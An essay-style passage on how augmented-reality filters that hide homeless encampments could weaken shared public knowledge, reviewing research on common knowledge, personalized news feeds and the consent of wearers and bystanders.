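Concern would probably fall furthest among wearers who were already sympathetic and learned about the problem mainly by walking past it. If the commuter occasionally gave money, or signed a petition when the city closed a shelter, the filter would remove the reminder. Davidai and colleagues' results with photographs suggest that knowing the figures would only partly replace it. The loss would be greater for slow, local problems that rarely make the news, and for problems that hurt the wearers themselves. Poor people who could not see how the rich live would have less reason to demand a change that would benefit them.

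Hostility might fall among wearers who mainly reacted to the tents with disgust or irritation, especially if they were more likely to call the police than to give. Wealthy wearers might also resist redistribution a little less, if the results from Boston and Denmark work in reverse. The residents would benefit from being left alone. But a wearer who cannot see the tents also cannot see the police take them down. She would walk past the same clean brick wall the day before and the day after, so the residents would lose the support of people who might have protested on their behalf had they known about the removal.

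Reports could replace seeing a problem firsthand if someone kept measuring it, published the results often enough for people to notice a change, and gave readers something they could do. China's pollution readings met those conditions. An annual citywide count of people sleeping outside is a poor substitute for seeing them under a bridge on a daily walk.

AR could also show people some of what it hides. *Towards Immersive Humanitarian Visualizations* (2022) describes how it might place the lives of distant people in a viewer's own surroundings, or show floodwater from a faraway disaster running down the viewer's street. That would get past the first step, noticing the problem, but it would not settle the others. In Sands's Boston experiment, people who walked past an actor posing as a poor man were less likely to sign the petition.

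## How separate views reduce what citizens know in common

A resident who cares about the encampment can give money on her own, but she needs other people to get a shelter built. The city council is more likely to change its budget if two hundred residents come to a meeting than if one writes a letter. Whether residents come depends on what each of them has seen and what each believes the others have seen, so a filter in one person's glasses can also affect neighbors who have never worn any.

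### Seeing what others see

The philosopher David Lewis gave an early formal account of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). He held that people have common knowledge of a fact when some situation meets three conditions: everyone has reason to believe the situation exists; it indicates to everyone that everyone else has reason to believe this; and it indicates the fact itself to everyone. Tents on a busy street come close to meeting all three. Filters that hide the tents break the first condition only for people wearing the glasses, but they break the second for everyone, including residents without glasses.

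In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe used common knowledge to explain public ceremonies. Many actions, such as joining a protest, make sense only if enough others do the same. At a ceremony, people see the event and also see one another watching it, so each can count on the others knowing. Chwe found the same logic in television advertising, where companies pay more per viewer to appear on popular programs if people want their products partly because others use them. A private message about the encampment could reach as many residents as see the tents, but none of them would know who else had received it.

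Suppose each resident who has seen the tents will attend a council meeting if she expects at least half her neighbors to have seen them too, and will otherwise stay home. If 80% of residents have seen the tents and people roughly know this, all of that 80% attend. If filters cut the share to 40% and people roughly know that, nobody attends. Residents who overestimate how many of their neighbors use filters might also stay home, even if almost everyone still sees the tents.

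The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a single person can determine whether a riot spreads. He gave each member of a crowd a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. In his example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, nobody follows and the riot ends with one broken window, although the two crowds are almost identical.

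Complaints about the tents could spread in the same way. If ten residents with thresholds from 0 to 9 walk past the encampment without filters, all ten complain. If the resident with a threshold of 2 wears glasses that hide the tents, the chain stops after two complaints, although nine people have seen the tents. If each of the ten has an even chance of wearing such glasses, the average number of complaints falls to about one.

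Granovetter's lineup is deliberately fragile. If four of the ten would complain whatever the others did, about two would still complain on average. Complaints also inform other residents. The resident with a threshold of 2 might hear her neighbors talking about tents, take off her glasses and look. The chain of complaints stops at her only if the filter hides the problem and she doesn't hear, or doesn't believe, the people who can see it.

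### The chance that two residents have both seen the tents

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly common experience can shrink. Suppose that 80% of a city's residents would pass the encampment in a given month, and that half of those wear a filter that hides it. Then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of residents have seen it. For two residents picked at random, the chance that both have seen it is

without filters: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

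with filters: 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

The filters halve the number of residents who have seen the tents, but they reduce by three quarters the chance that two random residents have both seen them. In general, if a share *p* of residents would pass the tents and a share *f* of those use the filter, the chance that *n* random residents have all seen them is [*p*(1 − *f*)]ⁿ. For a committee of five, the filters reduce this chance from 33% to 1%.

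This calculation makes three assumptions that are wrong in important ways: that filter use is unrelated to anything else about a person, that nobody hears about the encampment from the news, and that nobody talks about it.

Glasses that cost more than $2,000 will reach richer residents first. Suppose half the city is richer and half poorer, and 80% of each group passes the tents. If 80% of the richer residents who pass use the filter, and 20% of the poorer ones do, then 16% of richer residents and 64% of poorer residents have seen the tents. The citywide share is still 40%.

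| Two residents picked at random | Chance both have seen the tents, no filters | Both groups adopt equally | Richer residents adopt first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both richer | 64% | 16% | 3% |
| One richer, one poorer | 64% | 16% | 10% |
| Both poorer | 64% | 16% | 41% |
| Any two residents | 64% | 16% | 16% |

The citywide figure stays at 16%, because it depends only on how many people have seen the tents. But poorer residents still share much of their experience of the tents, while richer residents share almost none. If council members and large donors come mostly from the richer half, the people with the most influence over the encampment are the least likely to have seen it or to know anyone who has.

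News can restore some of this common knowledge. If a report reaches 30% of residents, whether or not they wear filters, the share who know about the tents rises from 40% to 58%, and the chance that two random residents both know rises from 16% to 34%. To bring that chance back to 64%, the report would have to reach two thirds of residents.

Conversation could do more to inform wearers. If a wearer talks with five people, each with a 40% chance of having seen the tents, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them has. But if the wearer is rich and talks only to other rich people, 16% of whom have seen the tents, the chance drops to 58%. Someone also has to raise the subject. People seldom mention things they assume everyone can see, so a neighbor without glasses may never bring up the tents.

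### Why some writers expect fragmentation

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that politics needs a world that people have in common. She compared this world to a table, which both connects and separates the people sitting around it. If the table vanished, they would still be facing each other, but nothing would connect them. Arendt thought people become sure that something is real because they see it from different positions and still recognize it as the same thing, so she did not want everyone to have the same view.

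On this account, a filter that outlined the tents for one wearer and translated a sign for another would do no harm, since both could still talk about the same encampment. A filter that erased the tents would remove the shared object they could discuss. So would a default setting that erased the tents for everyone, even though all the wearers would then agree. Arendt thought a common world could also end when people see it from only one perspective. A city where nobody sees the tents could therefore score very well on a measure of how closely people's views match.

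Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, applied Arendt's idea to AR in a talk summarized in USC Annenberg's *AI, AR, and Arendt* (2022). He started from her claim that authoritarians seeking power often begin by disabling this "common reality", and proposed that AR glasses could help them do it. Companies or political groups could aim AI-generated images at individuals, as advertisers already aim messages. AR and virtual spaces could also become so individualized that people no longer work out together what is real. Either way, Bay argued, political power would shift to device makers and content suppliers. In 2023 he followed the talk with an article, *Arendt in the Metaverse*, on the risks to factual truth and democracy.

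The commuter's filter fits Bay's second mechanism. Nobody is trying to mislead her, but she and her neighbors no longer see the same thing. His comparison with authoritarian rule fits less well, because twentieth-century propaganda mostly gave everyone the same message, so even people who doubted it knew what their neighbors had heard. Under personalized filters, a skeptic would first have to find out what each neighbor had seen.

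Strecker-Bischoff and colleagues, who introduced the term "personalized society", worry that separate views could leave a neighborhood or city without the common ground it needs in how its members experience public spaces. Shopfronts, for instance, might stop being landmarks that everyone recognizes. The researchers don't consider different views harmful in themselves, since filters can help people find their way or cope with too much information.

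They also expect money to determine who gets which view. Real-time personalization takes a lot of computing power, so continued use will probably require a subscription, while cheaper versions may carry advertising or sell users' data. In terms of the calculation above, richer residents might adopt the glasses first and choose what to hide, while poorer residents might follow later with filters that advertisers help design. Regular wearers could also come to find the unedited street lacking, which would make the glasses harder to give up. People without the glasses could then be left behind as public services begin to assume everyone has them.

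Strecker-Bischoff and colleagues write that some things should probably reach everyone unaltered, such as emergency exits, hazard warnings, information about government services, and basic facts about history and current events. The last category is hard to define, as the encampment shows. A tent under a bridge is evidence of a current event but not a statement about it, so a filter could remove the tents while leaving every news report about homelessness untouched.

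Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, focuses more on how people settle disagreements. He uses "synthetic reality" to mean a coherent environment in which machines have partly generated the content, the people and the conversations, so that each makes the others more believable. He points out that courts, newspapers and elections rely on old assumptions about evidence, including that a correction will reach the same audience as the false claim. If a campaign tells a thousand small groups a thousand different things, no single correction reaches them all, and each group may not know what the others believe.

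Ferrara thinks societies could end up either believing convincing fakes or believing nothing, including true evidence. A perception filter could push people toward both errors. If a neighbor showed the commuter a photograph of the tents, she would remember walking past a bare wall that morning and might reasonably decide that AI had generated the photograph. She would reject accurate evidence because she trusted her own eyes, and the neighbor would have no obvious way to convince her except to ask her to take off the glasses.

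Most of the incidents Ferrara collects are narrower than this. In one, which Hong Kong police described in early 2024, an employee joined what seemed to be a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues and then transferred large sums to fraudsters. The case shows that a fabricated scene can defeat a company's usual checks. It is much weaker evidence that a whole public could lose its shared reality, since the fraudsters needed to fool only one employee.

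*Filter Babel* (Sarkar, 2026) presents a thought experiment about Maya, whose media is fully personalized. She reads a novelist whom AI invented for her and watches a series that nobody else will see. When a colleague mentions a documentary about a disaster on Everest, she can't tell whether it is the one she saw, and she doesn't ask. That evening she turns down a dinner invitation, partly because nobody else would have seen anything she could talk about. She isn't lonely, because an AI companion discusses the series with her, but those conversations don't give her anything in common with the people at the dinner.

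Sarkar argues that such a life would also erode language. Words get much of their meaning from experiences that speakers share, and Maya's words would refer to things no one else had encountered. AI could translate between her and her colleagues well enough to keep the conversation going, which would hide how little they understood each other.

Sarkar borrows the idea of a private language from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that there could be no language whose words refer to sensations only the speaker can know. Maya's case is less extreme. Her experience and the commuter's are private only because nobody else happens to have had them. Maya could lend her colleague the novel, and the commuter could hand over her glasses. A few minutes of sharing could clear up some of the misunderstanding, if they noticed it.

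Sarkar also argues against the simplest remedy, giving everyone the same experiences, because people need some private experience to become distinct individuals with something to say. Personalized teaching could also make people better at judging evidence than broadcast media did. And Sarkar expects wars, pandemics and economic shocks to keep affecting everyone, however private their entertainment becomes. But a perception filter could edit what people see of some of these events, whereas with private entertainment alone, Maya would still see the tents on her way to the train.

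### What personalized news does to the public agenda

None of these writers measured a loss of common ground. The closest measurements come from online news and social media, which have been personalized for years.

Communication researchers use the term *public agenda* for the set of issues that people consider important. People can disagree about housing policy and still agree that housing is an issue they need to address. If personalization gave everyone a different list of issues, even this basic agreement would disappear.

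*Shrinking core?* (2016) found no such collapse in a representative survey of 1,556 people. Users of personalized news were more interested in less-discussed topics, but this was because they tended to be younger and better educated. Early adopters of perception filters will also differ from everyone else, so a simple comparison of wearers and non-wearers would exaggerate or hide the filters' effects.

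For *Common Core in Danger?* (Magin, Geiß and colleagues, 2021), 356 Germans kept a diary for two weeks in 2016, naming each day's two most important political issues and where they had learned about them. The researchers examined how varied each person's issues were, how concentrated they were on the top issues, and how much they overlapped with other people's. Relying on social media made no difference to the overlap. Relying on news media increased it, but only among people with more extreme politics.

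The null result for social media is reassuring, though feeds have changed a good deal since 2016. The other finding suggests that news outlets bring people at the political edges closer to the mainstream in a way that social media do not. But the participants chose their own sources, so people with extreme views who follow the news may already have been closer to the mainstream.

*From Personalized News Curation to Shared Issue Concerns in Fragmentation Era* (Choi, 2025) provides the closest counterpart to the chance that two residents have both seen the tents. Choi combined surveys with records of people's online news reading in South Korea, and counted two people as connected if they read about the same set of issues more often than other pairs did. Such connections became more likely as a presidential election approached. Shared ideology came to matter less to these connections, although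 Choi had expected it to matter more. People who were highly involved in politics also read more kinds of news as the vote drew near, and choosing news by hand was associated with more variety.

Like an encampment that everyone has to walk past, an election gives people who read different news a reason to look at the same subjects, and it does so on a known date. Choi's result suggests that a common event can bring people with personalized news back to the same subjects. Homelessness has no such date, so public awareness of it may depend more on shared streets than awareness of an election does.

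### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Experiments can separate the effect of a feed from the habits of the people who use it. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed consenting users' feeds for three months and surveyed their political attitudes.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. In half of their feeds, the researchers pushed down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. This cut the share of like-minded content from 54% to 36%. Content from the other side rose only from 21% to 28%, and neutral sources made up most of the difference. The researchers found no detectable change in any of eight measures of attitudes, including hostility toward the other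 party and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out changes of more than about an eighth of a standard deviation.

In Guess, Malhotra and colleagues' *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), some Facebook and Instagram users saw posts newest first instead of in the platforms' ranking. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw more content from politically mixed sources. Their attitudes did not change significantly, and neither did their political knowledge, the outcome closest to what citizens know in common.

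These results count against the strongest version of the filter-bubble theory, but they came from removing personalization after people had lived with it for years. Nyhan and colleagues warned that reducing like-minded content might not undo the effects of increasing it, and a later experiment found such an asymmetry.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either the platform's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Without the company's cooperation, they paid participants to stay on one of the two tabs X already offered. Some participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the study and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

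Switching the algorithm on moved users' political opinions to the right, but switching it off had no effect on them. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the political questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Neither switch changed hostility between parties or party loyalty.

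The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why earlier experiments found no effect from switching algorithms off. The explanation is uncertain because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may react differently for other reasons.

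The more worrying result for common knowledge is that news outlets supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 22% to 27%. If Magin and colleagues are right that news outlets keep politically extreme people in touch with the mainstream, the algorithm reduced the kind of content those people most needed. But participants who switched the algorithm on did not stop following news outlets, and Gauthier and colleagues did not measure whether users' lists of important issues became less alike.

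Changing the content more precisely can also bring people slightly closer. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts on X expressing hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds.

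*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 727 of the 1,256 participants were in the test of fewer hostile posts and 529 were in the test of more, each with its own comparison group. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts became about 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more became about 2.5 degrees colder. The margin of error was roughly two degrees each way. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of rising partisan hostility in the United States. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this did not last until the final survey.

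When asked whether the extension had affected their experience on X, 74% of participants said they noticed no impact. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team had removed no posts because of concerns about censorship. A user who scrolled far enough would still reach the hostile ones. People who saw less hostility felt less of it, which is partly good news for filters. But the result also means that a change to the feed can alter how people feel about millions of fellow citizens without most of those affected noticing.

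### How far feed results apply to the street

One argument for dismissing worries about perception filters draws on the 2020 experiments. Researchers made large changes to what people saw for three months, but the participants' opinions did not change. Participants also resisted the changes. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts, people clicked on, liked and shared a larger proportion of those that remained. Without intervention, only about one in five American Facebook users got more than three quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources. Perhaps software can do little to alter people's existing interests and loyalties.

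This kind of resistance depends on still seeing some of what is being filtered. Participants who saw fewer like-minded posts still saw about 92 a day and could click on any of them. Wearers whose filter removes every tent have none left to pay extra attention to. They could resist only by switching the filter off, and the people who most want a calmer walk have the least reason to do so.

The opposite reading is that feeds have small effects because people spend most of their lives outside them. Nyhan and colleagues offer a version of this explanation, noting that political content and news each made up about 7% of what a typical user saw on Facebook, and that people also learn about the world from television and friends. People would still notice their own rent going up even if their feeds contained nothing about rising rents. If so, ordinary experience limits the effects of feeds, and a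 perception filter could weaken that limit by editing the experience.

The experiment on X offers a weak test of which reading is right. If everyday experience protects people, a feed should change their opinions more on distant subjects than on those they encounter every day. Switching on X's algorithm shifted attitudes to the war in Ukraine by 0.12 standard deviations and policy priorities, which included inflation and crime, by 0.11. The effects were almost equal, even though Americans in 2023 had far more direct experience of prices than of the war. This is only slight evidence against the idea that everyday experience protects people, because a person can know exactly what groceries cost and still change her mind about whether inflation matters more than health care.

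These experiments are also limited as a guide to what would happen to common knowledge, because the researchers changed feeds for only a small number of people in a much larger public. In the Facebook study, about one in every 20,000 monthly US users had an altered feed. Nearly everyone the participants talked to still had the ordinary one. A participant who missed a story could hear about it from a colleague and could safely assume that other people had seen it. If half the population had missed the story, the participant could not have relied on either.

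*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would make a debate as a whole consistently less segregated. Gauthier and colleagues had found no significant change in hostility or party loyalty among individuals who made the same switch. The two results are compatible, because each person's feelings can stay the same while the pattern of who encounters whom changes. An estimate of what would have happened is less convincing than an experiment, but experiments on scattered individuals cannot detect a change in that pattern.

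Likewise, in the encampment calculation, the fall from 64% to 16% could happen without anyone changing their mind about homelessness. Surveys taken before and after the filters arrived might show no difference in attitudes, even if residents had become much less able to organize a complaint.

To test this, researchers would have to assign filters to whole groups, for example to everyone in some office buildings and nobody in others nearby. The filters could hide a harmless notice on a route all the workers use, such as one about a canceled bus service. Researchers could then ask each worker whether the service is running and how many colleagues know it was canceled, and count how many workers complain to the bus company. In a third set of buildings, they could give filters to only half the workers to see whether those who could still read the notice became less willing to complain.

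## Who consents to an edited view

The commuter freely turned on the calmer-walks setting that hides the tents, and she can take off the glasses at any time. She could tell a neighbor who objected that what she sees is her own business. But the people under the bridge never agreed to be hidden from her, and the city's voters never agreed to lose a common view of their streets. Her own consent may also cover less than she thinks.

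### What the wearer agrees to

In medical ethics, a patient's consent to an operation is valid if she has the relevant information, understands it, decides voluntarily, and can change her mind. A filter carries less risk than surgery and hardly needs a signed form, but the same four conditions help show where a wearer's consent is weak.

The commuter had very little information when she consented. She agreed to a *rule*, that the software should make her walks calmer. She did not agree to any *instance* of the rule, such as hiding these tents this morning, or to *learned changes* in the rule as the software infers from her reactions what else to hide.

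People can give valid consent to a filtering rule when it describes what it will remove. Executives let assistants throw out junk mail, and most people let software sort their spam. A man who is trying to stop gambling and tells his glasses to hide betting shops knows what is missing from his street. "Hide what upsets me" describes the wearer's reaction instead, so she would have to predict her own reactions to know whether it would remove a wasp, a billboard or a man having a seizure.

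Asking the commuter to approve every edit would fill this gap but defeat the filter's purpose. If the software made 60 edits on a 20-minute walk and she took five seconds to approve each one, she would spend a quarter of the walk answering questions. She would also learn about the tents from the question "Hide the tents under the bridge?" If she saw a list of the edits in the evening, she could object to future ones, but she would not have agreed to that morning's.

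Learned changes are easy to overlook because no single step looks like a new decision. Suppose the software dims billboards in March, mutes traffic in May, hides the tents in July and starts hiding people in September. The commuter's pulse falls each time, so the software is still following the rule she approved. But a patient who agrees to painkillers has not agreed to surgery just because both relieve pain. Likewise, the commuter's approval in March does not cover hiding people in September, so the company would have to ask her again.

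The commuter may also not know whose interests an edit serves. In their 2023 essay, O'Hagan and colleagues describe a shopper who lets AR guide him to bargains on vinyl records. The software shows him only one company's deals, or exaggerates the discount. He agreed to the guidance without knowing its purpose. The commuter would be in the same position if a property developer paid to edit out the tents near its new apartments.

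Many people do not understand what the technology can do. O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues (2022) surveyed 102 people for *Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality*, recruiting mainly from online groups for people interested in augmented reality (AR) and virtual reality. More than half did not know that AR headsets could remove things from a wearer's view. The general public presumably knew even less than these enthusiasts, though awareness has probably grown since.

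A wearer can also understand filters in general without knowing what a particular one is hiding. In *To See and Be Seen* (Regenbrecht, Knott and colleagues, 2024), 28 people wore working AR glasses in the atrium of a university building in New Zealand, while 26 others watched them without glasses. When wearers looked at paintings on the walls, virtual text and pictures covered so much of the artwork that some wearers learned from the bystanders what the paintings showed. Unlike the commuter, they at least knew something was underneath.

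### Defaults, discounts and dependence

People rarely change a setting until something goes wrong. In *Law, Virtual Reality, and Augmented Reality*, Lemley and Volokh (2018) discuss this problem with unwelcome sights in virtual worlds, such as naked avatars. Users can block them, but usually think to do so only after seeing the first one. Lemley and Volokh ask whether the law should accept that first intrusion, and conclude that the answer depends partly on how far the conduct departs from how strangers normally treat each other.

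Wearers don't notice when a filter first removes something from their view. If the filter is off when a commuter buys her glasses and the tents she passes distress her, she can turn it on. If it is on and she would have wanted to see the tents, nothing will prompt her to turn it off. Wearers can therefore correct a bad "off" default much more easily than a bad "on" default, which is a good reason to start with the filter off.

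Whether a wearer consents voluntarily depends on what she would lose by refusing. O'Hagan and colleagues point out that Amazon has used advertising to subsidize its hardware, and imagine AR companies doing the same. A subsidized headset might make its wearer look at advertisements, or detect a shop's prices and suggest buying through the headset maker's own platform. Such a discount merely adds an option as long as people who dislike its terms can afford the full price and can bear to go without a headset.

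Several of Regenbrecht and colleagues' participants doubted that wearing the glasses would be a free choice. One wearer said "you basically have the choice, but not really", because people who refused the glasses would miss out on information, job opportunities and a social life. O'Hagan and colleagues likewise expect AR headsets to be as hard to avoid as smartphones. These are predictions about devices that few people own. If they come true, a filter bundled with maps, messages and work tools will be harder to refuse than one sold separately.

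The pressure is more obvious when an employer or school supplies the headset. According to Lemley and Volokh, American courts generally hold users to terms they have not read, and would probably treat putting on a headset as agreement. They consider such consent even more fictional when someone could lose a job or an education by refusing. Workers could benefit from filters that spare them offensive images, but an employer might control the settings. A caseworker whose office made every applicant look calm would have consented to the filter only by staying in her job.

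The last condition, the power to withdraw, requires more than being able to take the glasses off. If they also correct the commuter's eyesight, she cannot see the bridge clearly without them. Living with the filter may also affect her decision about whether to stop. If she tries the unedited bridge after a year and puts the glasses straight back on, she may prefer the filter, or she may only have lost her tolerance for the street. Her choice would be more convincing if she made it after a few weeks without the glasses.

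Someone who moves to a quiet suburb knows roughly what it lacks and sees the rest of the city whenever she drives through it. Nobody calls her choice invalid because she didn't receive a list of everything she will no longer see, so these standards may seem too strict. But the commuter is not in that position, though she would be close to it if her filter named the kinds of things it removed and she sometimes saw her route without it.

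### The case for a "consent to augment"

The people under the bridge have no control over how the system shows them to its users. Köbis and colleagues found that participants gave less money to partners whose faces were blurred. They call for a wider debate about transparency, consent, and the effects of knowing that others can alter one's appearance. Their experiments measured only how participants treated the people they saw, so all three issues remain open.

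Kent Bye, who hosts a podcast on virtual reality, has proposed a principle of "consent to augment". It could mean that people have a right to know when someone is altering their appearance, to object, or to be asked first. The argument for such a right is that the wearer benefits while the edited person is harmed and can't change the headset's settings to prevent it. If an interviewer's software makes an applicant look bored, he may be turned down without knowing why.

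A right to be told could do harm on its own. Suppose the man under the bridge learns that one passer-by in five uses a filter that erases him. When someone walks past without reacting, he no longer knows whether she is rude, busy or unable to see him. He has learned something upsetting that he can do nothing about, and he may treat people with unfiltered sight as if they had erased him too. Lemley and Volokh also expect that the mere possibility of such alterations could change how people behave around anyone wearing AR glasses.

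They nevertheless think the law should, with few exceptions, let users fill their own displays with any sights and sounds they choose, even if others take offense or some wearers misbehave as a result. They call this principle "freedom of sensescape". They argue that such a display is very close to a person's thoughts and fantasies, so punishing someone for it would be like punishing a daydream or an unkind diary entry.

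American law offers considerable support to wearers who edit what they see. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene material in his own home. Libel and the main privacy claims an edited person might bring require an audience, so they do not cover an image that only the wearer sees. If a wearer shares the altered image with friends, Lemley and Volokh would still protect most such sharing as free expression, provided it does not mislead anyone. Their example is adding a Hitler moustache to someone's virtual figure as a political comment. They leave open whether the law should forbid sharing faked nude versions.

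They accept that companies may want to ban some private alterations or warn people about them, and that an injured victim could sue. They also admit that someone who secretly views a degrading version of another person may treat that person differently. They favor software that blocks sexual touching between strangers in virtual worlds until both people opt in. This is close to a consent to augment, but they do not extend it to images that only the wearer can see.

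The comparison with fantasy works best when the wearer knows the image is unreal. A man who imagines his boss as a clown does not come to believe she is one. But the speed daters whose software secretly altered their partners' smiles did form beliefs about those partners. The more a wearer relies on an edited view as accurate, the more it resembles false information about someone rather than a daydream.

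### The right to look away

A full consent requirement would also be a severe intrusion on wearers. Nobody has a right to be looked at. People cross the street to avoid a neighbor, close their eyes on trains and put on headphones so that strangers will leave them alone. Whether the reason is grief, exhaustion or dislike, they owe nobody an explanation. If a woman may stare at the pavement while she passes the tents, it is hard to see why she should need permission to have software hide them from her.

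Requiring wearers to ask everyone they see would also have absurd results. The rule would apply to sunglasses, which change the color of every face, and to a short-sighted man who blurs the street by taking off his glasses. An autistic shopper who needs software to fade a crowd could not get permission from each person in it. Anyone who refused would in effect control another person's vision, and the authorities could enforce the refusal only by inspecting what wearers see. Some of the people who wanted to be seen might be harassers whom the wearer has good reason to avoid.

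These are good reasons to reject a general duty to look, but they do not show that a filter is the same as looking away. When the commuter lowers her eyes, the man under the bridge can see that she is avoiding him. He can still speak to her, and she will probably notice if he collapses. When a filter erases him and mutes his voice, she may face him with a friendly expression without knowing he is there. A right to avoid someone does not obviously include a right to stop him from calling for help.

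The right to look away also shrinks when someone has power over another person. A judge may ignore strangers on the way to court but has to pay attention to the defendant. So does a doctor with a patient, a manager interviewing an applicant, or a city inspector counting tents. Someone who has been edited out of view has the strongest claim against people in these roles, because they owe him accurate attention whether or not they wear glasses. He can reasonably expect to be able to get an ordinary passer-by's attention in an emergency, but hardly to appear in her view every morning.

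### What bystanders and wearers say

In a 2022 survey, O'Hagan and colleagues asked 102 respondents how they would want to control eleven uses of AR by people near them. They could allow a use unconditionally, allow it until they objected, forbid it unless the wearer asked and they agreed, or forbid it altogether. For many of the uses, more than 60% chose one of the two middle options, so most wanted a say, though they disagreed about whether the wearer should have to ask first or they should have to object.

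Respondents worried more about headsets reading their physical and emotional states than about headsets altering their appearance. More than 80% wanted those states to be off limits to strangers by default. More than half would let any wearer, even a stranger, remove things from view by default, and nearly 70% would let friends alter their appearance by default.

This result may overstate acceptance of editing, because the survey described removal with two examples, ignoring a person and making the surroundings quieter. Someone who approved might have been thinking of traffic noise. Four fifths of respondents were under 35, and many knew face filters from Snapchat and Instagram, where the results are usually playful and everyone can see them. By the end of the survey, nearly 70% were at least somewhat uncomfortable with the prospect of everyday AR in public.

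People object more when they picture specific changes to others. In *When Filters Escape the Smartphone*, Bonner, Mathis and colleagues (2023) showed 24 people in the UK a virtual-reality simulation of 18 AR filters, from name badges to cartoon heads. Participants cared most about whether the person who wore a filter had chosen it. When interviewed about changing traits such as race, age, gender or disability, 14 of the 24 accepted people altering themselves but not others. Some worried that someone could use filters to reverse a transgender person's chosen appearance or add religious clothing to people of another faith.

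Nineteen participants worried that filters could lead to discrimination, and 19 worried about a loss of dignity. They picked these worries from a list the researchers supplied, which probably produced more of them than an open question would have. None of the filters removed anyone from view. Bonner and colleagues also see a case for the viewer, and ask whether people should have to see frightening or offensive images that others choose to wear.

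The glasses in Regenbrecht and colleagues' study added information rather than removing it, but they created a similar imbalance. Each participant wore a card with details of an invented character, and the glasses displayed more made-up data beside it, such as how often the person blinked. Bystanders could not see this data, and wearers felt uneasy about having it. People wanted the glasses to be inconspicuous when they imagined wearing them, but recognizable when they imagined being bystanders.

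One participant suggested making human beings a "protected entity" that the glasses could not scan. But glasses have to detect people to leave them visible, so a complete ban on scanning could prevent the protection that the man under the bridge needs. Detecting that people are there is much less intrusive than identifying them. A rule that left everyone visible would require only detection, while a system that respected each person's preferences would also have to identify people or read a signal from them.

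Any system of consent to augmentation faces a serious difficulty, because a headset may have to identify people to find out what they have consented to. More than 70% of O'Hagan and colleagues' respondents liked the idea of setting preferences in advance for headsets to follow automatically, but about three quarters were concerned about strangers' headsets identifying people. In an earlier study they cite, participants were uneasy about a service that used facial recognition to look up people's privacy wishes. A badge or phone signal would avoid facial recognition, but headsets could then respect the wishes only of people who carried one.

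Many existing privacy tools protect bystanders by blurring them or even removing them from the wearer's view. This suits someone who wants to avoid a camera, but it harms a homeless man who wants passers-by to notice him. Asking not to be recorded is different from asking not to be erased, and a system with only one privacy switch could grant the first request by violating the second. None of the three studies set out to ask homeless people, or others whom comfort filters might often remove, which protection they would choose.

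### Whether private choices can add up to public consent

Suppose every wearer in the city meets all four conditions. They know what their filters hide, understand the consequences, choose freely and can stop. The city then votes on whether to pay for a shelter. Each voter has consented to her own view, but democratic decisions are also supposed to rest on a kind of consent, from voters who have a fair chance to learn what they are deciding. The voters were never asked as a group whether they would accept fewer of them seeing the street unfiltered.

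One wearer does little damage. In a city of 100,000 voters, one more person filtering out the tents lowers the share of voters who have seen them by at most a thousandth of a percentage point, and that person gets a calmer walk every day. Each person can choose sensibly and the group can still end up with a result that most of them would reject. Valid private consent does not prevent this, just as drivers who each freely choose to make a trip can create a traffic jam that nobody wanted.

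Voters have always been ignorant of many things, and democracies manage anyway, partly because mistakes can cancel out. If there are 400 tents in the city, one resident who guesses 200 and another who guesses 600 are right on average. Filters optimized for comfort would tend to hide distressing things such as tents, so most guesses would be too low and the errors would not cancel out. This could happen even if personalized filters showed every resident a different street.

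Political filters could cause harm even if every user fully understood them. O'Hagan and colleagues imagine rival presidential campaigns each offering supporters images to overlay on the world. A supporter could knowingly consent to a filter that mocked or hid the other side, but her opponents would still have to share a country with people who had chosen not to see them as they were.

The public would also find it hard to change its mind. If a city held a referendum on whether filters may hide encampments, many voters would not have seen one in the past year and might reasonably conclude that the question was unimportant. The commuter has the same difficulty with her own filter, but she can settle the matter by taking off her glasses, while a city needs thousands of people to take off theirs.

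Whether this could justify limiting private choice depends on whom the limit would affect. A government with the power to make citizens look at tents on the street could use it to make them look at government posters, and a general ban on filters would harm people who need them for medical reasons. The feed experiments also give little reason to expect large, quick changes in political opinion. Requiring everyone to see the street unfiltered would therefore be a drastic response to a harm that nobody has measured.

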